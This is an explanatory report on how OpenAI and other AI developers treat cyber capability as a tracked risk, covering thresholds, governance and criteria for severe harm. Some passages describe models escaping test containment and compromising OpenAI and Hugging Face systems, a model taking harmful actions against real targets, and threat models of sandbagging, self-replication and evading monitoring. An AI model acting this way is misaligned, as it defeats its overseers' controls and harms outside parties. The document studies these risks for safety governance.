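# Cybersecurity as a tracked risk category in frontier AI evaluation

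## What is a tracked risk category, and what does it require of a developer?

A tracked risk category is an area of ability, such as hacking or biology, that an AI developer measures in each of its major models. The developer measures it because a model with enough of that ability could cause harm on a very large scale or help someone else do so. If a model reaches a level of ability that the developer described in advance, the developer must have certain protections in place before releasing it. At the highest level, the developer must have protections in place before continuing to build the model.

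The term "tracked risk category" comes from OpenAI. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of a December 2023 document, lists three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Self-improvement means a model's ability to speed up AI research, including research that makes the model itself more capable. The cybersecurity category covers both defence and attack because they require many of the same skills.

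OpenAI tracks all three categories because they could cause what it calls severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It deliberately set this bar high and leaves much smaller harms, such as a ransomware attack that cripples one firm, to its other safety work. Cyberattacks could cause severe harm in roughly two ways, through a great many ordinary attacks at once or through a few attacks on systems that a whole country depends on. The two cyber thresholds more or less follow that split.

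Those thresholds use several terms from computer security. A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could take advantage of, and an exploit is a working method of doing so. Finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of the document, attributes most of the harm to building and using exploits, and much less to finding individual flaws. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so even users who install every update remain exposed. A hardened target is a system whose owners have taken serious measures against attack. The framework's example is Apple's phone software, for which exploits that work without any action by the victim are rare and valuable.

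### From threat model to decision

The process starts from a threat model, a stated account of who could cause what harm with a model, and how. For cybersecurity, OpenAI describes two routes to harm at the High level. Malicious users could automate existing kinds of attack until the added volume upsets the balance between attackers and defenders. A model with High cyber capability that can also act alone for long periods could itself get past the company's sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring, which would compromise the company's ability to track every other risk.

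The company derives capability thresholds from the threat model. These describe things a model might do, or help a person do, that would meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm. Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical.

OpenAI then evaluates every frontier model it plans to release, AI agents that mark a substantial advance even if only its own staff will use them, and changes in how it offers an existing model, such as publishing the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Testers try to bring out every capability an attacker could, using the highest settings, the best supporting software available, and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

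Most of the tests are automated, and each has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance that suggests the model may have crossed the capability threshold. Human experts or outside evaluators also do slower work, which the company calls deep dives, to check whether the automated scores reflect what the model can actually do.

The scores go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. It also weighs how sound the tests were and any other evidence it has, so a model can score above the indicative threshold without being judged to have reached High.

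If a model has crossed a capability threshold, or seems likely to, OpenAI prepares a Safeguards Report. The report lists how the planned deployment could lead to severe harm, matches each possibility to particular safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work, and estimates the residual risk that remains with them in place. OpenAI considers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. For malicious users, it can argue that the model refuses harmful requests even when users try known jailbreaks, that monitoring would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. For misaligned models, its possible arguments include that the model reliably follows instructions or that it has no access to anything it could use to do damage.

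The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes stricter ones. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision and formally accepts any residual risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

The OpenAI executives who make these decisions also appoint the group that advises them, for one-year terms. OpenAI notes that the executives can decide without the group, so that it cannot "filibuster". Outside evaluators take part when the company thinks a release warrants it and finds the arrangement feasible. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, a standard OpenAI does not quantify. Only the board can overrule management in this process. The company does commit to publishing its test results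 and reasoning for major releases, with redactions where it sees a need, so outsiders can dispute its judgement afterwards.

OpenAI may also lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change adds no meaningful risk overall. It must then announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

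### The two thresholds and what follows from them

In OpenAI's general definitions, High means a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Critical means it opens a new kind of route to severe harm "with no ready precedent". The table paraphrases the thresholds, most closely for cybersecurity.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations, end to end, against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating both the discovery and the exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities. | Equipped with tools and without human intervention, the model can find and develop working zero-day exploits, of every severity level, in many hardened critical systems in the real world; or, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry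 out novel end-to-end attack strategies against hardened targets. |
| Biological and chemical | The model gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can itself complete the full process of making a biological threat through connected equipment, with no human involved. |
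| AI self-improvement | The model is worth as much as a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024. | The model amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. |

For cybersecurity, the High threshold is mostly about volume. The attacks may be familiar, but the supply of skilled people no longer limits their number. "Reasonably hardened" and "operationally relevant" leave room for judgement, and the word "including" means that a model could remove a bottleneck in a way the threshold does not list. The Critical threshold is about reach and novelty. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model meets the zero-day condition if, given suitable tools and access, it can discover previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them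 against a wide range of well-defended systems without human direction. Either of the two Critical conditions is enough, so a model that finds zero-days across many critical systems meets the threshold even if it could not plan a campaign on its own.

A developer assesses a model separately in each category, and the results can differ widely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, rates Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement.

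The practical difference between the levels lies in when the obligation begins. For a High model, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases the model to the public, and must secure its own systems while it develops the model, so that nobody steals it. Even at this level cybersecurity has an extra requirement. The company must also put safeguards against misalignment in place before it uses the model widely in-house, which it does not ask for at High in the other two categories. That follows from the route in which the model gets past the company's own controls, because such a model need not be on sale to do damage. (Self-improvement is the lightest case, where High calls only for security controls.)

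For a Critical model, the obligation covers development itself, whether or not the company plans to release the model. An unreleased model at that level could still cause severe harm if someone stole it, an insider misused it or it acted on its own. The 2025 text therefore requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

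OpenAI's framework gives detailed examples of safeguards for High but none for Critical, the level with the heaviest obligations. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In August 2026, with Astra possibly at that threshold, the rewrite was still in progress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Research categories

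OpenAI tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Capabilities that don't meet these criteria but could still contribute to severe harm go into "research categories", for which the company is working on threat models and tests but has not yet set thresholds. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, distinguishes tracked categories by their "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards".

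There are five research categories. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. Sandbagging means performing worse in tests than in real use. Autonomous replication and adaptation is a model's ability to copy itself, resist shutdown and gather resources. The other two are undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological capability.

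Research categories have no High or Critical level of their own, but several affect what the tracked cybersecurity category requires. If a model is High in cybersecurity and also has long-range autonomy, OpenAI requires a Safeguards Report on misalignment as well as on misuse. If a model might be sandbagging, testers must either overcome the sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's real ability.

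### How the list changed

The December 2023 beta of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. OpenAI graded each as low, medium, high or critical, and called its cut-offs speculative. The beta also defined the harm at stake more loosely than the later version did, using the same economic figure but referring to "many" people instead of "thousands".

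Cybersecurity is the only one of the four original categories that kept its name and scope in version 2 of OpenAI's framework. OpenAI removed persuasion because it did not fit the definition of severe harm and many of its problems need society-wide answers. The company now addresses it through rules on political use and investigations of influence campaigns. OpenAI also split CBRN. It kept biology and chemistry as a tracked category but made nuclear and radiological capability a research category, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified and nobody can study it fully outside a classified setting. Model autonomy was split too, with self-improvement becoming a tracked category and long-range autonomy and self-replication becoming research categories because their threat models were not yet mature enough.

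The cyber thresholds also changed. In 2023, a model could reach the critical level by producing zero-day exploits "across all software projects", which, taken literally, no test could show. Version 2 requires them for many hardened critical systems, a lower bar that a finite set of tests can provide evidence for. The alternative condition, about novel attack strategies from a high-level goal, stayed the same. At the high level, the 2023 text required high-value exploits against hardened targets, or whole operations carried out from a detailed strategy that a person supplied. The 2025 text requires only "reasonably" hardened targets and makes removing bottlenecks the central idea. It is harder to say whether that bar rose or fell, though a model could probably meet the newer wording first.

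OpenAI changed the rule for acting on a grade more than it changed the grades. Under the beta, it scored a model with the same tests before and after mitigations. It could deploy the model only if the second score was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that score was high or lower. In one of the document's two worked examples, which concerns cybersecurity, staff discover a better prompting technique and forecast that a model will reach critical within six months. The company may not continue training the model until mitigations bring the risk back to high. In version 2, OpenAI called repeating the tests on a safeguarded model a flawed approach. Safeguards no longer change the capability finding, and the company examines them one by one. This seems an improvement, because a model that refuses the testers' questions will score low on a rerun, and that score is weak evidence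 of what a determined attacker could still get from it.

OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels at the same time, explaining that they had played no part in its preparedness work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, grants that the levels could be called non-functional but defends them as a scale that helped people think about how dangerous different models were. OpenAI is right as far as obligations go, since neither level required a safeguard. But in cybersecurity, medium meant roughly that a model could help an experienced attacker do key tasks in less than half the time, and version 2 has no name for a model that can do that but no more.

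OpenAI now keeps a second list. In May 2026 it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, while describing the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document's risk tiers are cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which is closer to the 2023 list than to the 2025 one.

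## Why is cyber capability grouped with biological, chemical and self-improvement capabilities?

OpenAI lists cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement together because it judges that each creates a risk that meets the same five criteria. It drew partly on Meta's safety framework for these criteria, which it defines roughly as follows.

- Plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes that leads from frontier AI to severe harm.
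- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of the capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible threat model reaches OpenAI's line for severe harm.
- Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". OpenAI suggests the tools of 2021 as the baseline.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or nobody has a feasible way to remedy it.

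Cyber capability meets the last two criteria only because both are broader than their names suggest. A familiar kind of harm counts as net new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of person. Harm that people can repair meets the fifth criterion if they feel it immediately.

The Preparedness Framework gives a threat model for each tracked category and briefly explains what changed from 2023, but it does not apply the criteria to each capability in turn. The table does this, using reasons from that document and some from the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI's document for regulators. The verdicts and the reasons in italics are inferences.

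| Criterion | Cyber | Biological and chemical | Self-improvement | Persuasion | Nuclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes. Automation multiplies existing attacks, or new exploits reach military and industrial systems. | Yes. A model helps a novice make a known agent, or an expert make a new one. | Yes. AI research speeds up until oversight cannot keep pace. | Yes. Influence operations and election interference are possible routes. | Doubtful. A builder still needs fissile material, special equipment and classified expertise. |
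| Measurable | Yes. *A model either breaks into a test system or fails to.* | Largely. Tests cover five stages, from idea to release. *Nobody can safely test the whole process.* | Partly. OpenAI has separate tests for it. *A sustained speed-up shows only after months.* | Weakly. OpenAI prefers monitoring after release to tests before it. | No. Full study requires a classified setting. |
| Severe | Yes. A single actor could cause a catastrophe. | Yes. A new agent could kill millions. | Yes, indirectly. New risks emerge faster than anyone can identify them. | No, in OpenAI's view. | Yes. *One weapon could kill many thousands.* |
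| Net new | Partly. *Attacks are old.* Their automated volume would be new. | Yes. The comparison is with a novice using the tools of 2021. | Yes. OpenAI calls the risk net new. | Partly. *Propaganda is old, but cheap tailored persuasion is not.* | Unclear. *States already have weapons, but a small group with one would be new.* |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Often instantaneous. *Much of the damage is repairable.* | Irremediable. Society has few safeguards against a new agent. | Potentially irremediable, according to OpenAI. | Probably neither. *Critics dispute this.* | Both. *The harm is immediate and permanent.* |
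| Status since 2025 | Tracked | Tracked | Tracked | Dropped | Research category |

Nuclear capability would be near the top of any list that ranked dangers by severity. OpenAI took it off the tracked list because outsiders cannot study it properly and because building a weapon involves physical obstacles that no model removes. The company still trains its models to refuse to help build such weapons, and it plans to consult the US government on how to assess the risk. The tracked list is therefore better read as the set of severe risks that OpenAI thinks it can test for and act on. Cyber fits that description unusually well because few other dangerous abilities have such visible changes in measured performance. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise (a set of security puzzles, each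 solved by finding a hidden string) in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November.

OpenAI does not apply the measurability criterion strictly, though. One of its two definitions of Critical self-improvement is a fivefold speed-up that lasts for several months. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* estimates that confirming such a speed-up would probably take at least four generations of models, but notes that the definition is meant as a backstop. It accepts the change to nuclear capability as sensible prioritisation, but objects to leaving a risk off the main list just because nobody can measure it yet. It argues that OpenAI should judge such risks qualitatively in the meantime and treat a suspected High capability as High.

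*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects more broadly that criteria like these cover only dangers that somebody has already named. The 2023 framework had a separate entry for "unknown unknowns", which OpenAI removed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, another LessWrong commentary, welcomes the removal, arguing that the entry never made sense and that OpenAI ignored it. This dispute matters less for cyber than for autonomy, since people have been describing routes from hacking to large-scale harm for decades.

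### Why cyber stayed and persuasion went

When OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category, it made arguments about severe harm and society-wide solutions. It also cited its work with C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from, and its support for state laws on the same subject.

Experts quoted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) disagreed about the change. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said OpenAI had ignored context, because persuasion may be an existential danger to a child or to someone in an authoritarian state. An AI safety researcher who spoke anonymously thought the change was reasonable, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and is more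 amorphous and ambivalent than help with a biological attack or a cyberattack.

Having both good and bad uses can't be what separates persuasion from hacking, because hacking skill serves both at least as much. (Goldman and Kahn mention researchers at Cornell and MIT who found that chatbots could get people to question conspiracy theories.) A better reason is that persuasion is amorphous, which makes it harder to test. A test can show whether a model breaks into a system, but nobody has an equally clear sign that a model could swing an election, short of letting it try. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2026, when it wrote that monitoring after release handles influence operations better than tests beforehand.

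*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* found only one technical ground for excluding persuasion, the fifth criterion. The paper accepts that a developer has good reason to leave a harm off the list if people can deal with it after it starts. But it argues that a very persuasive model could talk people out of doing so, and the harm would continue even though it was reversible in theory. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* supports the removal, but expresses some concern about models that manipulate or deceive.

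Which risks make the list also depends on how much harm a risk must threaten to qualify. For its legal obligations, OpenAI counts risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. Both figures are far below those in the Preparedness Framework. The legal list includes harmful manipulation and nuclear weapons, although OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and has not worked out levels for it. Cyber is on both lists, and its top two tiers on the legal list repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. So cyber's inclusion doesn't depend on which harm threshold OpenAI uses, whereas persuasion's seems to.

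### Misuse by outsiders

In both cyber and biology, the most obvious danger is that a person will use the model to do harm. A shortage of skilled people has limited how much harm malicious groups can do in either area, and a capable model supplies some of the missing skill. OpenAI's legal framework describes the risk in the same words for cyber and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons: "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors".

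However, OpenAI has somewhat different people in mind for biology and cyber. Its biology example is a terrorist who consults a model to solve problems in developing a weapon, while its cyber example is a professional hacker who automates attacks and carries out more of them. The High threshold for biology accordingly concerns novices who gain an ability they lacked. The High threshold for cyber doesn't mention novices, and a model could cross it by multiplying the output of people who already know how to attack. OpenAI's legal framework describes the equivalent tier as substantial help to "small organizations". At the Critical threshold, the cyber threat model extends to "unilateral actors", who could cause a catastrophe without anyone else's cooperation.

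Because the categories are alike, OpenAI uses one set of example safeguards against malicious users for every tracked category that needs them, and its experience with one category carries over to the next. As Axios recounts, OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High level for biological weapons, and in July it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High. When Astra's early results came in a year later, OpenAI cited that episode as precedent in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and wrote that it would apply "the same principle" to cyber. Cyber then reached the Critical level before biology did, when Astra became the first model to receive that designation from OpenAI because of its hacking ability.

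### When the model is the actor

Cyber also resembles self-improvement in that the harm may not need a malicious person. A model that acts against its developer's intentions could carry out an attack itself, or an outsider could subvert it into doing so. This is harder in biology, because a model would need laboratory equipment to make a pathogen, whereas a network attack takes place on computers, where the model already works. When OpenAI released Astra, its *Safety overview* (2026) described protections against harmful cyber actions, "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment".

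This possibility also gives cyber an importance that the other two categories lack. A developer manages all of its risks with computer systems, including the sandbox that contains a model during a test, the monitoring that checks its actions and the access controls that protect its weights. A model with enough hacking skill might defeat those systems, and if it could also work alone for long periods, it could do so without human direction. The developer could then no longer trust its measurements of the model's biological capability or its safeguards against misuse of that capability, and its protections against every other risk would be doubtful too. A failure of the safeguards against biological misuse, by contrast, would generally leave the sandbox and the monitoring working.

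OpenAI states this argument briefly in its High threat model for cyber, and it lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets at the Critical level, along with military and industrial systems. For the argument to hold, the model must have hacking skill and be able to act alone for a long time, an ability that OpenAI lists only as a research category. The model must also try to get past the controls, either on its own or because someone steers it into trying.

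Some evidence for this argument emerged in 2026. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that models in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and then systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The models defeated a developer's containment on their own, which is the beginning of the chain, but the incident stopped well short of the end because OpenAI was able to investigate and respond.

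The models were also running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see the full extent of their abilities. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI says, based on later tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. That is some reassurance about released models, but less about testing, because measuring dangerous cyber capability requires running the model with few refusals and good tools, the conditions in which it is most able to escape.

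OpenAI's response reached far beyond its cyber research. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. It also began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning, and of all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra. Slowing its training in general suggests that OpenAI did not see cyber as a self-contained hazard. The company added that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

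According to both LessWrong commentaries, in 2025 OpenAI drew too narrow a conclusion from the argument. Cyber is the only category in which a High rating clearly triggers safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* points out that OpenAI describes several categories as posing misalignment risks but requires the safeguards for only one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* tentatively suggests that in-house use of a model rated High in self-improvement should trigger them too. OpenAI does list a misalignment report as a "potential response" when a model has long-range autonomy and is rated High in any category. This would narrow the gap, but the same commentary says it is unclear when it applies.

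The critics seem right about self-improvement. A model that does a large share of an AI company's research has many chances to weaken the company's controls, whether or not it is good at hacking. The argument about persuasion is similar. In both cases the worry is that a capability would disable the response to it, so anyone who accepts this reason for treating cyber specially should find it harder to dismiss the case for tracking very strong persuasion.

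### Where cyber differs

Cyberattacks happen every day, and the people who defend against them have long practice. That is not true of biological attacks, let alone of runaway AI research. Much of the damage from cyberattacks can also be repaired. An organisation can restore its data from backups, replace its machines and resume work, at a cost. When someone finds a software flaw, the maintainers can write a patch and send it to every user. A vaccine against a new pathogen takes far longer to develop and produce, and people have to receive it one at a time.

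Cybersecurity differs from the other categories most in how much defenders need the capability. OpenAI calls all of its tracked categories dual-use, meaning that the same ability has beneficial and harmful applications. In cybersecurity, the two applications share most of their steps. A defender must find a flaw before fixing it, and often has to show that an attacker could exploit it before anyone will prioritize the repair. An attacker does the same work and then uses the result. An AI developer that sees only the request may be unable to tell whether it came from a defender or an attacker. Biology has this problem too, but far fewer people have a legitimate need for its most dangerous knowledge than maintain or test software.

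Restricting the model therefore does some harm to security as well as convenience. Axios reports that OpenAI acknowledged that limiting Astra's cyber capabilities would also stop some agencies and businesses from legitimately working on their own weaknesses, at a time when attacks with AI were increasing. OpenAI had allowed for this in its 2025 framework, where it wrote that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability, and made help with defensive tools and policies part of the response to a High cyber rating. It set no comparable requirement for a High biology rating.

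Whether a more capable model helps attackers or defenders more depends largely on who gets it first and how quickly they act. OpenAI speaks of a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI gives defenders an advantage that may not last. The idea assumes that defenders can find and repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. That seems plausible for a large software company with its own security staff, but many other organisations are in a weaker position. A water utility, for example, may have nobody to install a patch. In *Daybreak for frontline defenders*, OpenAI says the people who protect water, electricity, local government and finance often have small staffs and budgets and complex, ageing systems.

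### How well cyber meets the criteria

Biological capability meets the "net new" criterion more clearly than cyber capability does. If a novice could not have made a biological weapon with the tools of 2021 but can with a model's help, the danger is new. Criminals and states were breaking into networks long before 2021, and OpenAI's own threat model for High cyber capability is about automating "existing cyberattacks". Cyber still qualifies because the criterion allows for a change in scale, cost or actor. But persuasion would qualify on the same grounds, since AI also makes propaganda cheaper and more plentiful, so this allowance does little to explain why OpenAI tracks cyber and not persuasion. Critical cyber capability fits the criterion better. OpenAI's concern there is with attacks that use novel flaws or methods, which it considers the most serious because they are "unpredictable and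 scarce".

The fifth criterion divides the category in a similar way. An attack that shuts down a power grid does its harm at once. A rise in ordinary attacks could cost hundreds of billions of dollars over a year, but although each victim is harmed immediately, the total builds up slowly enough for governments and companies to respond. Such a rise might never include a single incident above the $1 billion line in OpenAI's legal framework. Some cyber harm is irreversible, such as the theft of secrets or the death of a patient because a hospital's systems were down. Even so, cyber fits the list better at the Critical level than at the High level, where most of the obligations begin.

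*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that misuse of a hosted model, one available only through the developer's own service, is relatively low-stakes in both biology and cyber. Someone will probably misuse the model on a small scale first, and the developer will notice and can then withdraw it. The commentary does not conclude that cyber should come off the list. It raises the concern that OpenAI's High threshold is too vague and requires automation, when a model might greatly strengthen human attackers well before it can automate attacks.

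The commentary applies this argument to both cyber and biology, but the argument is stronger for cyber. Small misuse of a hacking tool leaves victims who can report it, whereas the first successful misuse in biology could be the catastrophe itself. In a footnote, the commentary distinguishes capabilities that even one team must not be able to misuse from those that become dangerous only when a hundred teams misuse them. High cyber capability, with its emphasis on volume, looks like the second kind. Critical cyber capability belongs with biology in the first kind, where early warning is much less useful.

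Speed weakens the argument even where volume is the concern, because the argument assumes the developer has time to act between small misuse and large misuse. OpenAI told Axios that its models could work alone for longer, which made brute-force attacks possible, and an attacker who no longer needs a person at every step can expand a campaign quickly. The developer also has to understand what it is seeing. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in *The Defender's Window* that the company had underestimated what its models could do in real-world attacks. It misjudged them even though they were running on its own machines, where it could observe them best.

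Withdrawal also works only while the developer controls the model. If someone steals the weights, or a company publishes them, nobody can recall the copies or monitor their use. OpenAI expects the capability to spread anyway. It wrote in its *Cybersecurity action plan* that frontier cyber capability is unlikely to remain concentrated, and in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that misuse may be viable with any frontier model in the industry. The expected spread answers the point about hosted services, but it also limits what one company can achieve by tracking the risk, because its safeguards cannot stop an attacker who uses someone else's model. They can delay attackers' access to the best tools, which is valuable mainly if defenders use the time.

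This early-warning reasoning doesn't apply to a model that gets past its developer's controls before release. The model has no customers yet whose misuse could serve as a warning, and it might defeat the monitoring meant to detect the problem. On this point, the case for tracking cyber capability is stronger than the case for tracking biological capability, even though biology fits the written criteria more closely.

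## Do other developers and governments track cyber risk in the same way?

Most large AI developers include hacking on their short lists of dangerous capabilities, and laws and codes in the European Union, California and New York also cover cyberattacks. The main exception among developers is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its central safety policy has no cyber threshold, but in 2026 the company withheld models from the general public largely because of how well they could hack.

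### Developers that set a cyber threshold

Version 3 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) defines "critical capability levels", which work much like OpenAI's thresholds. They cover cyber, CBRN weapons, AI research and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is close to the persuasion category that OpenAI dropped. A model reaches the cyber level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before releasing such a model widely, DeepMind must write a safety case (a structured argument that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level), and an internal governance body must accept it.

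The first version of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had two cyber levels, both based on what a model could do. One covered models that could automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations, and the other covered models that could enable an amateur to carry out a severe attack. The 2025 level refers to harm instead. Harm is closer to what people are worried about, but it is harder to test, because someone has to estimate how much more damage attackers would do with the model as well as what the model can do.

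Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It started from outcomes Meta wanted to prevent, three of them in cybersecurity: a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, the discovery and exploitation of critical zero-days in popular software before defenders could patch them, and fraud large enough to do widespread economic damage. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of these outcomes, Meta would stop developing it. If a model gave significant help without uniquely enabling the outcome, Meta would not release it until safeguards had lowered the risk.

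The word "uniquely" could make these consequences less strict than they look. If attackers could already get the same result with another company's model, Meta's would not count as critical. This is a judgement about marginal risk, the risk that one developer's model adds to what is already available. A competitor's careless release could therefore move Meta's model below the critical threshold, even if the model itself had not changed.

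Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2025) lists CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy as "tracked capabilities". Microsoft rates each from low to critical, and commits to pausing development and deployment if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (July 2025) that includes cyber offence among the areas with "red lines" that no model should cross.

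### Why Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Anthropic's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still gives it as the current version. The policy sets thresholds for four kinds of AI system:

- Systems that significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
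- Systems that can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
- Systems with enough access and independence that they could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- Systems that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams, with AI research as the first case to test.

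For each threshold, Anthropic describes what it plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low. It says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

Anthropic's definition of "catastrophic risk", given in a footnote, helps to explain why cyber is missing. The term covers the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". This is a much higher bar than either of OpenAI's definitions of serious harm. The case for including cyber is weaker if a developer counts only threats to civilisation.

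Anthropic once expected to set a cyber threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed "Cyber Operations" as the one capability that needed significant investigation but had no threshold yet. The policy defined this as the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, for example by discovering new chains of zero-day exploits. Anthropic waited because it did not yet know where the threshold should be or what safeguards it should require, and because it thought stricter safeguards might be unnecessary, since defenders could use the same skills. It did not apply the argument about defenders to CBRN weapons, where it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities".

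Anthropic intended to decide on a threshold in a later version of the policy. Until then, it planned to consult experts, run specialised tests before or after release, and consider giving some users more access than others.

Instead, Anthropic removed the entry when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. In its announcement of version 3.0 (2026), it said preset thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it anticipated. Its models had approached some of them, and nobody could say for certain whether they had crossed them. It also argued that one company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone, and that governments had been slow to act. These reasons concern the whole system of thresholds, and Anthropic did not explain why it had stopped listing cyber in particular.

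The nearest thing to an explanation is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of the same month. The company wrote that it would rather study a few risks closely than spread itself thin, and it listed its criteria for choosing them:

- The potential damage is great, and so is the likelihood of it.
- AI clearly adds to the risk that other technologies and background conditions create.
- The scenario is believable in light of history. Kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging get lower priority, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern.
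- Other considerations include whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether early warning is hard to get.

Anthropic did not publish an assessment of cyber against these criteria, but the result would probably be mixed. Attacks are common and AI makes them easier. But NotPetya, the 2017 attack often called the costliest in history, did about $10 billion of damage by a White House estimate, far too little to destabilise the world. Small-scale misuse of a hacking tool also tends to give some warning. The criterion about history could support either conclusion, since automation is a reason to expect a change from the past. In the same appendix, Anthropic mentions its monitoring of AI use in cyberattacks as an example of its safety work on a wider range of risks.

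In August 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report under the new policy. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that cyber had no chapter or rating of its own but calls it the "single heaviest driver of change" in the document. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest cyber model at the time, with internet access and without its usual safeguards. In some runs, the model took harmful actions against real targets. Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low" mainly because of these actions, but acknowledged that its formal argument probably still supported "very low".

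Cyber risk also influenced less visible decisions. Anthropic measured its defences against distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs) partly by how much cyber skill the copy gained. It also decided to move towards keeping customer data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because a hacking campaign can consist of many requests that each look harmless.

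In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called it "odd, even now" for Anthropic to leave cyber out of its core threat models. He understood the argument that cyber is not catastrophic enough on its own, but thought Anthropic needs to deal with it in practice.

### What the law requires

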